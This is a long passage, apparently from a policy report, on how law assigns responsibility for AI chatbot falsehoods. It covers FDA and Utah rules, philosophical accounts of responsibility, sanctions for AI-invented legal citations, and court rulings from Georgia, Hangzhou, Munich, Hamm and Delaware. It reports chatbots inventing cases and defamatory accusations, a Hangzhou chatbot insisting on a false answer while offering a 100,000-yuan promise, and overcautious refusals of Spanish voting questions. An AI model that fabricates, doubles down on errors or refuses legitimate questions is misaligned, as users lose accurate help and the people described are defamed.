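American law also starts from intended use. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then require evidence before the software goes on sale. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify. This distinction fits the criterion of how easily users can check the output, although physicians in the CORA study missed errors too.

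A general-purpose chatbot can fall outside the FDA's rules for diagnostic tools if its maker presents it as a source of information. Someone with chest pain may ask either product the same question and get the same answer, even though only the diagnostic tool's maker has had to submit evidence to the FDA.

States regulate the practice of medicine and can experiment with it, but they can't waive federal law. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla waives some state requirements for 12 months and specifies that this is not an endorsement of the product. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device, whether it needed the FDA's permission, and whether a machine may prescribe at all. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), both state and federal laws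 reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's pilots have gone ahead while such questions remain unresolved.

Federal policy seems to be loosening in some respects. From 28 December 2026, makers of certified health-record systems will no longer have to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic. Without that information, a hospital can hardly judge how strictly to supervise a tool. Utah's draft would instead require hospitals to obtain the information before they use one.

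### When one chatbot does everything

All these schemes assume that an application has a purpose. ChatGPT can write a story, explain fractions, discuss a rash and describe a local politician in a single conversation. One standard wouldn't suit all of these tasks, because medical standards would ruin the story and standards for fiction would make the advice about the rash dangerous. A company can also avoid most duties based on intended purpose by stating in its terms that the product isn't for medical use.

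One approach is to set quality controls by question rather than by product. A small program detects the subject of each question and applies stricter rules when the stakes are high, such as a higher confidence threshold, a search of approved sources or a link to an official website. The program would make adjustments that the models themselves don't seem to make, since those tested on UtilityBench were about equally cautious in every subject.

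The detection program also makes mistakes. Suppose that 30,000 of a million questions are medical, and that the program recognises 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It catches 28,500 medical questions and misses 1,500. It also flags 19,400 questions that aren't medical, which is about 40% of everything it flags. If a flag triggers an extra search, each false alarm delays the answer by a few seconds. If it triggers a refusal, the company will wrongly refuse 19,400 questions and will soon feel pressure to weaken the program.

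The missed questions are unlikely to be random. "My baby has slept all day and won't feed" contains no medical term, but it may be more urgent than a question full of them. A question about how long a character could survive with a burst appendix might come from a novelist or from someone with a bad stomach ache. When the purpose is unclear, it is safer to treat the question as real, because a line about when to call an ambulance barely inconveniences a novelist.

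The other reply is to base duties on foreseeable use. The Star reports that health has become one of the most common subjects people ask chatbots about, and a company can see this in its own records. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't stop people from asking those questions. There is some legal precedent for considering more than a product's stated purpose. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. A court in Hangzhou has similarly suggested a higher duty of care for health uses, and a New York bill would single out advice that normally requires a professional licence.

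The duty can grow with the number of people who ask about a subject and the harm an error would do them, so it would have limits even if a product has hundreds of millions of users and nearly every use is foreseeable. A company that receives a million questions a day about medicines can afford to measure its error rate on them, publish the result and test the product with real patients. It wouldn't have to do the same for a dozen questions about beekeeping law, nor would a small developer whose story-writing tool gets an occasional question about a headache.

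The two replies work best together, because foreseeable use determines which subjects a company has to prepare for and detection determines which answers get the stricter treatment. Voting is probably the easiest place to start, because companies know the date of each election and the official source for every state. They would still have to test in languages other than English. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, Innovating for the Public Good found that 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. When the chatbots answered in Spanish and cited an official source, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish.

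## How responsibility divides among developers, deployers, professionals and users

Suppose a voter-information app gives someone the wrong date and they miss an election. One company trained the model, another built the app, and the voter could have checked the date on the state's website. Any of the three might be "responsible", but the word has several meanings.

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to somebody who can ask questions, judge the answers and impose consequences. This definition comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies it to machine learning. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty.

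The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often confuse responsibility with liability. Either can exist without the other. An employer who deserves no blame may still have to pay for a crash that a careless employee caused. A minister may have to explain a civil servant's mistake to parliament. A blogger who copies a chatbot's false date without checking it deserves some blame even if nobody can sue.

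### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn can do harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over it.
2. The maker of a learning machine can't predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. The person operating it can't either.
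4. So nobody is responsible for the harm it does in such cases.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. No programmer told the lift to do this. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, so it has to find another way to deal with the gap in responsibility. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) extends the argument to language models. Engineers, product designers, platform owners and users can each blame the complexity of the system, because none of them controls a specific answer.

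The first premise is too strong if it requires a person to foresee the particular outcome. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't know which child will step into the road, but we still blame the driver for taking the risk. A person is responsible if they could have foreseen that kind of harm and made it less likely with reasonable effort.

The second premise is true of individual falsehoods. Nobody at DeepSeek knew that its model would give 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday. But a developer can measure how often a model invents birthdays and decide whether to reward it for saying "I don't know". Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote, saying that a statistic about how well most lifts perform doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible.

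We can hold people responsible for risks even though safeguards can't guarantee accuracy. Suppose a company knows that its model gets 30 doses in 1,000 wrong, could cheaply reduce this to 10, and decides not to. Then 20 of the 30 errors result from that decision, even if nobody can tell which 20.

One of Matthias's own examples supports this objection. A program looks for lung cancer in places that have no pathologist, and its programmer has made missed cancers rare by accepting more false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer did the best anyone could and doesn't deserve blame. This reasoning suggests that a programmer who balanced the two kinds of error badly would deserve blame. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, similarly concludes from Karaca's work that whoever decides how much each kind of error counts is responsible for that moral judgment.

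Matthias was thinking mainly of machines that keep learning during use. The model behind a typical chatbot stays the same between updates, so the developer can test the version the public will get. Retrieval makes this testing harder because web pages change, but someone at the company still decides which pages the system may use.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the user. A lawyer can look up a court case in a few minutes, but a parent may have no good way to check a dose.

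The argument therefore fails in most cases, but not all. A harmful falsehood may be nobody's fault if the developer has reduced errors as far as it reasonably can and the user had no reason to doubt the answer. The remaining question in those cases is who pays for the harm, and Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, criticise "fatalists", who think responsibility gaps can't be closed, and "deflationists", who think they don't exist. They worry that people who can easily excuse themselves will take less care. That worry seems right, and it is a reason not to accept "we couldn't have predicted it" from a company that never measured its error rate.

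Developers can also use a measured error rate as an excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%, which means 600 wrong diagnoses among 10,000 patients. As long as the program performs that well, its developers can call every wrong diagnosis expected, and if it does much worse, they can blame a "bug". They should have to justify those 600 errors before release and explain any additional ones afterwards.

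### Many hands

The "problem of many hands" is that so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to tell whom to blame. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, say the problem arises because no single person in a company makes all the decisions, separate teams build separate parts, and the software depends on other software and on hardware. Language models add more contributors, because many companies build products on a model that a different company trained for general use.

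Suppose a legal research tool would produce 80 answers with invented cases if nobody took precautions. The developer could halve that number through training, the company that sells the tool could halve it by looking up each cited case, and the law firm could halve it by checking the answers. If all three act and their precautions work independently, 10 bad answers remain. If none of them acts, each can truthfully say that the others could have prevented many of the errors.

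But each of the three could also have prevented 40 errors alone, which adds up to 120 rather than 80. Blaming the law firm therefore doesn't reduce the developer's fault, because blame isn't a fixed amount that the parties share. Compensation does have to be divided among them, because the victim should receive it only once.

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, an October paper, also hold that sharing responsibility doesn't dilute it, and that the shares need not be equal. They assign it to four groups according to the influence each has:

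- Developers should build systems that are robust and honest about their limits.
- Institutions, such as hospitals and newsrooms, should set policies, train staff and create ways to hold people to account.
- Users are responsible for what they ask and for what they do with the answer.
- Societies set the laws and norms.

In one example, a user asks a model to "demonstrate" that a medical treatment works and then presents the text as an objective summary. The user frames the request deceptively, the model complies and perhaps invents references, and an institution may accept the result without checking it.

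Germani and Spitale are less convincing when they leave it to users to elicit humility from a model with careful prompts. In the experiments described earlier, prompts that asked for caution had weak or erratic effects, while training with penalties had large effects, and a developer can do that training once for everyone. Germani and Spitale accept that no prompt can guarantee a true answer, and that more of the burden falls on the system's design when users lack expertise. "Societies" is also too vague a party to hold to account, because no one in particular can be required to answer for a society. A legislature or a regulator would be a better candidate.

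The public seems to expect less of users than some academics do. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 48.9% of participants thought regulators and governments should address the harms of generative AI, 46.7% named AI companies, and 11.6% named end users. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) analysed research on generative AI in higher education and found that the companies providing the tools were the least visible group of actors. The usual advice to "use AI responsibly" also makes users responsible without mentioning these companies.

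### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest person working with it can take the blame despite having had little control, while the technology keeps its reputation. The title compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored recurring problems with a clogged filter. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had switched off the car's built-in safety features. The local police chief nevertheless said Uber was probably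 not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

The safety driver had been looking down, so some blame was probably fair, but Elish argues that the blame can be out of proportion to the person's control. That doesn't always happen, though. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and the manufacturer got the blame.

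A reviewer who has one hour to approve a stack of AI-written reports may not have time to check them properly. Even experienced physicians accept wrong answers that come with a plausible source. If a reviewer lacked the time, information or authority to catch an error, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job.

AIhub adds that these people do unnoticed work that prevents failures. A paralegal who deletes two invented cases every week makes the software look reliable, and may then take the blame for one they miss.

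### Four ways to divide responsibility

Responsibility could go to whoever controls the error, whoever profits, whoever can check most easily, or whoever was warned. The table applies these principles to an invented case in a court filing and to two earlier examples.

| | Invented case in a court filing | Wrong dose for a parent | False conviction for a flat applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the error | Developer, seller of the tool, lawyer | Developer, deployer | Developer, deployer, landlord |
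| Profits | Developer, seller, lawyer | Developer, deployer | Developer, deployer, landlord |
| Can check most cheaply | Seller (does the case exist?), lawyer (what does it say?) | Deployer, with a pharmacist | Landlord, by asking the applicant |
| Had a usable warning | Lawyer | Usually nobody | Perhaps the landlord |

Control is the best guide to blame, since it is unfair to blame people for what they couldn't affect. Profit is a better guide than control to who should compensate the people harmed, because a company that keeps the revenue from 970 right answers without compensating the 30 people harmed by wrong ones has little financial reason to improve. But making no money doesn't reduce a charity's blame for giving away a carelessly made medical chatbot.

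It is useful to ask who can check something with the least effort, because the answer can divide one task between two parties. A company can write software once to look up every case its tool cites, while thousands of lawyers would each have to repeat the search. But judging whether a case supports an argument takes a lawyer who knows the argument.

Warnings should count for the least, because a company can print a general notice at almost no cost.

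### Invented cases in court

Fabricated legal citations are a good test of these principles because judges investigate them and publish what they find. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding the truth and misleading the court.

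Damien Charlotin's database of legal decisions involving AI-hallucinated material had 129 entries in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal-data company Vaquill. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes any decision that discusses the AI use in more than passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material, so not every entry is a punishment. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was used.

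Britain has the same problem on a smaller scale. In *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), the barrister Matthew Lee counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by September. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a £16 million dispute between two oil companies in which a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented.

Courts mostly apply rules that are older than chatbots. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applies lawyers' professional duties to generative AI and requires managers to set clear policies on its use. Some courts have added new rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes one state's rule change requiring filers to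 verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate.

The penalties vary widely. Vaquill lists 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 158 include a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment is $3,000, and the largest is about $110,000, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Only 116 entries include a professional sanction. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

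Courts tend to punish lawyers more harshly when they hide the problem. In the *Lnu* case, the court wrote that it might have been more lenient if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they filed their correction. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that a federal judge asked a Cleveland lawyer for copies of four cases that didn't exist. The lawyer sent 1,395 pages of other cases and admitted using AI only when the judge asked directly. The federal court imposed a $7,500 penalty, and in November Ohio's Supreme Court suspended the lawyer indefinitely, partly for neglecting other clients.

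Some corrections make an error harder to spot without fixing it. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims the cases were supposed to support, and the court called it a cover-up. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that his quotations didn't exist, removed the quotation marks, and kept his inaccurate account of the cases. Deloitte's corrected report for the Australian government raised a similar suspicion because it kept claims and found new sources for them.

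### Whether it is fair to put the burden on lawyers

Lawyers are mostly responsible for language model errors in their filings. They decide what to file, can look up a case in minutes, charge for their judgment, and have had more than three years of warnings. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, they have both the information and the authority to stop these errors.

Responsibility is harder to judge for the people around the lawyer. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, took responsibility for the filing even though he had received it at the last minute. His lighter treatment makes sense because he had less time to check it. Clients usually have no control over such errors but can still suffer for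 them. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, a penalty that also hurts the client.

The lawyer's fault also doesn't excuse the company that sold the tool. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product built for legal work, and the appeals court warned that errors remain possible even with tools from trusted legal publishers. A company that markets its product for legal research can foresee that lawyers will file the results, and it can check that the cited cases exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Nadia Hicks, 2026) describes software from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million.

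Professional discipline does little to expose the companies whose tools produce fake cases. In 466 of the 587 entries for American lawyers (79%), the database describes the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". If judges routinely asked which product and version the lawyer had used, they would at least find out which ones repeatedly produce fake cases.

### Whether penalties work

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) hoped in 2023 that the publicity around one lawyer's fake cases would deter others, but later called that hope naive. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and there were 361 in 2026 by early October. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 466.

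These numbers could have risen without lawyers becoming more careless, because many more filings now involve AI. Suppose lawyers used AI for 10,000 filings last year, 2% of which contained a fake case, and for 50,000 this year, 1% of which did. The number of bad filings would rise from 200 to 500 even though the rate had halved. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints it examined in Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. The estimate is uncertain, since one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings.

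The penalties may also be too small to change habits. Checking 20 citations at three minutes each takes an hour. If that hour is worth $300 and the usual penalty is $3,000, skipping the check saves money on average whenever the chance of a penalty is below 10%. Suspension and public embarrassment are further risks, but a busy lawyer who has never had a problem may not think of them. Automatic checks, by the research tool or by the court when it receives a filing, would depend less on fear of punishment.

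### People without lawyers

People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or 59%. No professional body can suspend them. Rule 11 still lets a federal judge penalise them or reject their arguments, but the case for putting most of the burden on them is much weaker. Nadia Hicks notes that they often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer.

Litigants without lawyers can use the Free Law Project's lookup page to check for free whether a case exists. The page doesn't show whether the case supports their argument, and the commercial services that flag overturned cases require a subscription. A litigant who does everything a layperson reasonably could may still file a bad argument based on a real case.

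More of the responsibility therefore falls on the developer and the deployer. A chatbot that answers legal questions could look up every case before citing it, and several AI assistants can already connect to the Free Law Project's collection. Refusing to discuss law would avoid the errors, but it would leave these users with even less help.

Courts could run the same check on each new filing and ask about any case they can't find, before the other side spends money looking for it. They shouldn't impose a fine because of a failed search alone, since no database is complete.

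### Accountability inside an organisation

Under Bovens's definition, somebody has to give an explanation and somebody else has to be able to demand it. For a company that sells a legal research tool, this would take at least five things:

1. A named owner. One person answers for the tool's factual errors and has the authority to delay a release.
2. Documented error targets. For example, no more than one cited case in 1,000 may be invented, and sources must support at least 98% of the claims.
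3. Release criteria. The company tests the version that customers will get and holds it back if it misses a target. To be 95% confident that fewer than one case in 1,000 is invented, it would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen citations and find no fakes.
4. Incident reports. For each serious error, staff record what went wrong, whom it affected and what they changed, and they tell the customers who received it.
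5. Outside audit. Someone the company doesn't control chooses the sample and publishes the result.

Naming an owner makes it harder for anyone to avoid responsibility by pointing to the many other people involved. Setting a target in advance limits the excuse that a poor result was just a bug. Publishing the records would also help victims, who, as Silk points out, otherwise have to prove a system wrong against a company's own evidence of how well it works.

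Written policies are not enough. The lawyer who removed the quotation marks led the AI subcommittee at a firm with its own AI policy and over 200 trained staff. He had to pay $2,500 himself, but the court imposed no penalty on the firm. In the *Lnu* case, the court imposed a two-year certification requirement on the firm itself, which gives its managers a reason to check that people follow the policy.

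The public evidence about developers is incomplete. OpenAI has published error and abstention rates for some of its models, but neither its Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution sets an acceptable error rate. LexisNexis comes closer to setting a target by promising "hallucination-free" linked citations. None of this shows who inside these companies can stop a release because of factual errors, or whether anyone has done so.

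Oumi, and separately Xu and colleagues, conducted outside audits of Google's AI Overviews, but they worked from public searches and couldn't require Google to explain or fix anything. Nolla's monthly reports to Utah on its acne patients are closer to what Bovens describes, because they go to the government that authorized the pilot.

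## What courts and legislatures have decided about liability

Utah can require Nolla to report on its patients, but a person harmed by a falsehood usually wants the company to stop repeating it or pay for the damage. An injunction ordering the company to stop may not require proof that it was careless. Compensation usually does require it, because most claims fall under fault-based liability, in which the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm from a defect however careful it was.

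Wachter and colleagues proposed a general duty of truthfulness, but courts have had no such duty to apply, so they have used older law on reputation, negligence and advertising. AI companies won two of the most important rulings, in Georgia and Hangzhou. Google lost the next two, in Munich and Delaware, though neither ruling ended the dispute.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, he got a summary containing an invented accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. He sat on the foundation's board, knew that the model's training data ended before the lawsuit began, and had seen repeated warnings about errors.

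Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes three grounds, each of which would have been enough:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it.
- **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts against such errors "industry-leading", and Walters did not dispute this.
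- **Harm.** Walters conceded that he had suffered none. He couldn't get punitive damages either, because he had never asked for a retraction.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all because it knew the model would hallucinate. The court replied that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every error regardless of the care it took, which is in effect strict liability. That seems right, but a narrower argument might have been stronger. Walters could have named a specific, affordable precaution, such as training the model to abstain when a user asks about a document it can't read, and shown that OpenAI had neglected it.

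Eric Goldman's blog points out that OpenAI is large enough to set the industry standard by which courts would judge it. But American judges don't have to accept an industry's usual practice as careful enough. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for two barges that sank in a storm because its tugs lacked radios that could have received the weather forecast, even though most tug companies didn't supply them. A court could similarly find that a careful company would discourage its chatbot from guessing, even if none of its competitors did.

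The ruling comes from a trial court in one state, and few people who read a false accusation know as much as Riehl did. Inforrm, a media-law blog, says that as chatbots become more accurate, people may trust them more, which would make it harder to argue that nobody takes their output as fact. It also says Walters would probably have struggled in England, where a claimant has to show serious harm to their reputation.

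### The Hangzhou ruling

In 2025 a user asked a Chinese chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the claim in December 2025. The chatbot's promise did not bind the company because a chatbot is not a legal person, the company had not used it to make such an offer, and the user could not reasonably rely on the promise.

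The court then had to choose between strict and fault-based liability for the false information itself. Chinese producers are strictly liable for defective products, but the court classified the chatbot as a service because its output has no stable, standardised quality that anyone could inspect. It also thought that strict liability would burden providers too heavily and hold back innovation. The company would therefore be liable only if it had failed in one of three duties:

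1. It must review illegal and harmful content strictly. It does not have to guarantee that everything else is accurate.
2. It must tell users prominently that AI wrote the text and that it may be wrong. Professional questions that involve people's safety or property need a specific warning.
3. It must use the technical measures common in the industry, so that the service is about as reliable as the market average. Services for healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship must do more.

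The company had fulfilled all three. The lawyer Liang explains that liability under this approach depends on the provider's conduct, so an error alone is not enough.

Neither side appealed, so the ruling is final. However, CTILS notes that the user had suffered no actual harm, and it remains unclear what the court would require if a wrong answer injured a child. The third duty also requires little of a company that could easily do better than average. Under the "negligent falsehoods" standard, by contrast, it would matter whether the system could feasibly have recognised the error.

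### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes". It linked the publisher and its subsidiary to unrelated companies, listed the features of the supposed scam, and advised victims on what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about one of the other companies, and that warning did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

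The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form. They filled in the form, but on 10 February a similar overview still appeared. Google asked for more information two weeks later.

On 28 May LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law distinguishes between directly causing an infringement and contributing to it. Ordinary search engines only contribute, and have to act only after someone tells them about an obvious violation. The court held that Google had directly caused this infringement. The overview answered the query in its own words and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, and only Google could influence the algorithms that produced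 it.

Google relied on earlier rulings that protect search engines. The court replied that those rulings exist because nobody could navigate the internet without search engines, whereas people can manage without overviews. It also said that treating Google as only a contributor would leave a gap in the publishers' protection, because they could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims, and Google would have to act only on obvious violations.

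Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher is liable for a false headline that is complete in itself, even if readers could learn the truth from the article inside. It added that an overview would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. This reasoning is convincing, especially because so few readers open the links.

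The court's ruling went beyond the invented connections. Google pointed to customer reviews that complained about unanswered letters and missing digital content. The court held that Google had turned these complaints into its own statements, and that reviews by unknown users did not prove them true. On this reasoning, Google could be liable even for an overview that accurately summarises a false page.

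The order is provisional, awards no compensation and covers only specific claims in two overviews. Because German law allows such an order without a finding of fault, the court did not decide how careful Google has to be. It left open whether the duty to check a statement begins only after a complaint, since the publishers had complained. It also found that the overviews did not indicate they might be unreliable, so a prominent warning might have made the outcome less clear.

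Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). Disputes about provisional orders cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, so the publishers' case could get there only through a full trial.

### Other German rulings

In April 2025, a cosmetic clinic's chatbot told a questioner that the clinic's two managing directors, who call themselves Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had any specialist training. In two further answers, the chatbot gave them specialist titles that don't exist. A consumer association sued, and on 12 May 2026 OLG Hamm, a higher regional court, ruled against the clinic. The case can go directly to the Federal Court of Justice.

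The clinic argued that the chatbot was autonomous, that a contractor had built it, and that its source material contained no false claims about the directors. The court answered that the chatbot was a technical tool and that the clinic had enough control over it. After the complaint, the clinic had easily stopped the false answers by having the contractor instruct the chatbot to reply neutrally to questions about specialists and filter out the word itself.

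However, the filter can also block true answers. The clinic's website once advertised other doctors there as genuine specialists, and the chatbot can no longer describe anyone that way. Checking the directors' names against a list of qualifications would have prevented the error while still allowing true answers.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the Hamm ruling with a Canadian one from 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his trip. A tribunal rejected the airline's attempt to treat the chatbot as separate from the company and ordered it to pay him about C$650. The passenger's reliance was more reasonable than that of the user in Hangzhou, since an airline's website is an obvious place to learn about its fares.

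In June 2026, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the Hamm ruling as not final, with permission to appeal. A decision by the Federal Court of Justice would carry much more weight than any of these rulings, but because the Hamm case concerns a company advertising its own services, the decision may not settle what Google owes to the subject of a search.

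Other German courts have reached similar conclusions under different laws. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, notes that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable under competition law for AI Overviews, and that a Hamburg court applied the law on reputation to a claim a chatbot had made up. LG Berlin II (2026) dealt with a perfume company's trade mark claims over AI answers about imitation scents.

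Claimants do not always win. The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* mentions a surgeon whose similar claim failed, although the court agreed that Google can be liable. Even when an overview counts as Google's statement, the claimant must still show that the statement broke the law. Even the Munich court refused to ban the statement that the publishers worked with a debt collector, because it did not consider the statement damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

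### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained publicly in December 2023 that Bard, then Google's chatbot, had linked him to a white supremacist. In July and August 2025 he wrote to Google's legal department. He is now suing over 22 statements that he attributes to Google's AI products between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims that he committed sexual assault and shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

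Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. At this stage, a Delaware judge asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win if his factual claims are true, so the ruling does not establish that Google did anything wrong.

Google argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the statements. Adams pointed to two people who had asked Starbuck about false claims, and to a chatbot's "admission" that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about him. She also let Starbuck rely on a chatbot's output stating that Google had deliberately engineered the chatbot to damage the political opponents of Google's executives.

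Both admissions are poor evidence because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of other people's conversations, and a product that generates false criminal convictions can also generate a false user count. Adams accepted them only as possibilities that the parties could investigate later.

Starbuck's warnings to Google are a better basis for the claim. If he told the company which statements were false, and it could have stopped them but did nothing, that would be evidence of actual malice. However, the court had not seen the letters and did not know which statements, if any, they identified.

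Google relied on its disclaimers and on the *Walters* ruling. Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence about which warnings the reader received, and she had no such evidence. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. On harm, Starbuck's account of his distress, including his fear of an attack on his family, was enough for the case to continue.

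Google assumed, for this stage of the case only, that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on the question. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck brought a similar case against Meta and later dropped it, so that case will not settle the question either.

### Why the results differ

| | Walters | Hangzhou | Munich | Starbuck |
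|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose statement is it? | Not decisive, since the reader did not take it as fact | The promise was not the company's | Google's own | Undecided |
| Effect of a disclaimer | Helped defeat the claim | Part of the company's duty, which it met | The chance to check sources is no defence | Left for later |
| Care required | That of a reasonable publisher; no actual malice towards a public figure | Industry-standard measures, and more in health | None needed for an order to stop | No actual malice towards a public figure |
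| Harm | None | None shown | Damage to business reputation | Emotional distress is enough to proceed |
| Result | OpenAI won | The company won | Provisional order against Google | The case continues |

These results conflict less than they seem to because the cases differed in two ways. The Munich publishers sought an injunction, while the other claimants sought money. Google had received complaints in both of its cases, but OpenAI had not received a retraction request. A company that ignores a specific, well-supported complaint can no longer argue that it had no way of knowing about the error.

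People can't complain about a summary they have never seen. A liability rule that relies on complaints therefore works much better for publishers and activists, who search for their own names and can pay lawyers, than for most of the people chatbots describe.

The legal effect of a disclaimer depends partly on who suffers the harm. In the Hangzhou case, the claimant was the user, and the warning told him what kind of service he was getting. In defamation, the victim is someone other than the user, so the warning matters mainly as evidence of what readers believed. Suppose ten landlords read a false report that an applicant has a fraud conviction, and a warning leads seven of them to check it. The warning reduces the harm, but the other three landlords still reject the applicant.

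The experiments on disclaimers suggest that most readers probably heed warnings less than those landlords do. Riehl had much more reason for doubt than a line of small print gives. Courts should therefore ask what a warning led actual readers to believe. If printing a warning were enough to avoid liability, companies would have little legal reason to make their answers more accurate.

### New York's S7263

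New York bill S7263, which a state senator introduced in April 2025, would let people sue companies whose chatbots give "substantive" advice of a kind that only a licensed professional may give. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, explains that people could recover their actual losses, plus lawyers' fees if the violation was wilful. A company would have to disclose that its chatbot is not human, but it could not defend itself by arguing that users knew this. By March 2026 the bill had advanced in the state Senate but was not law.

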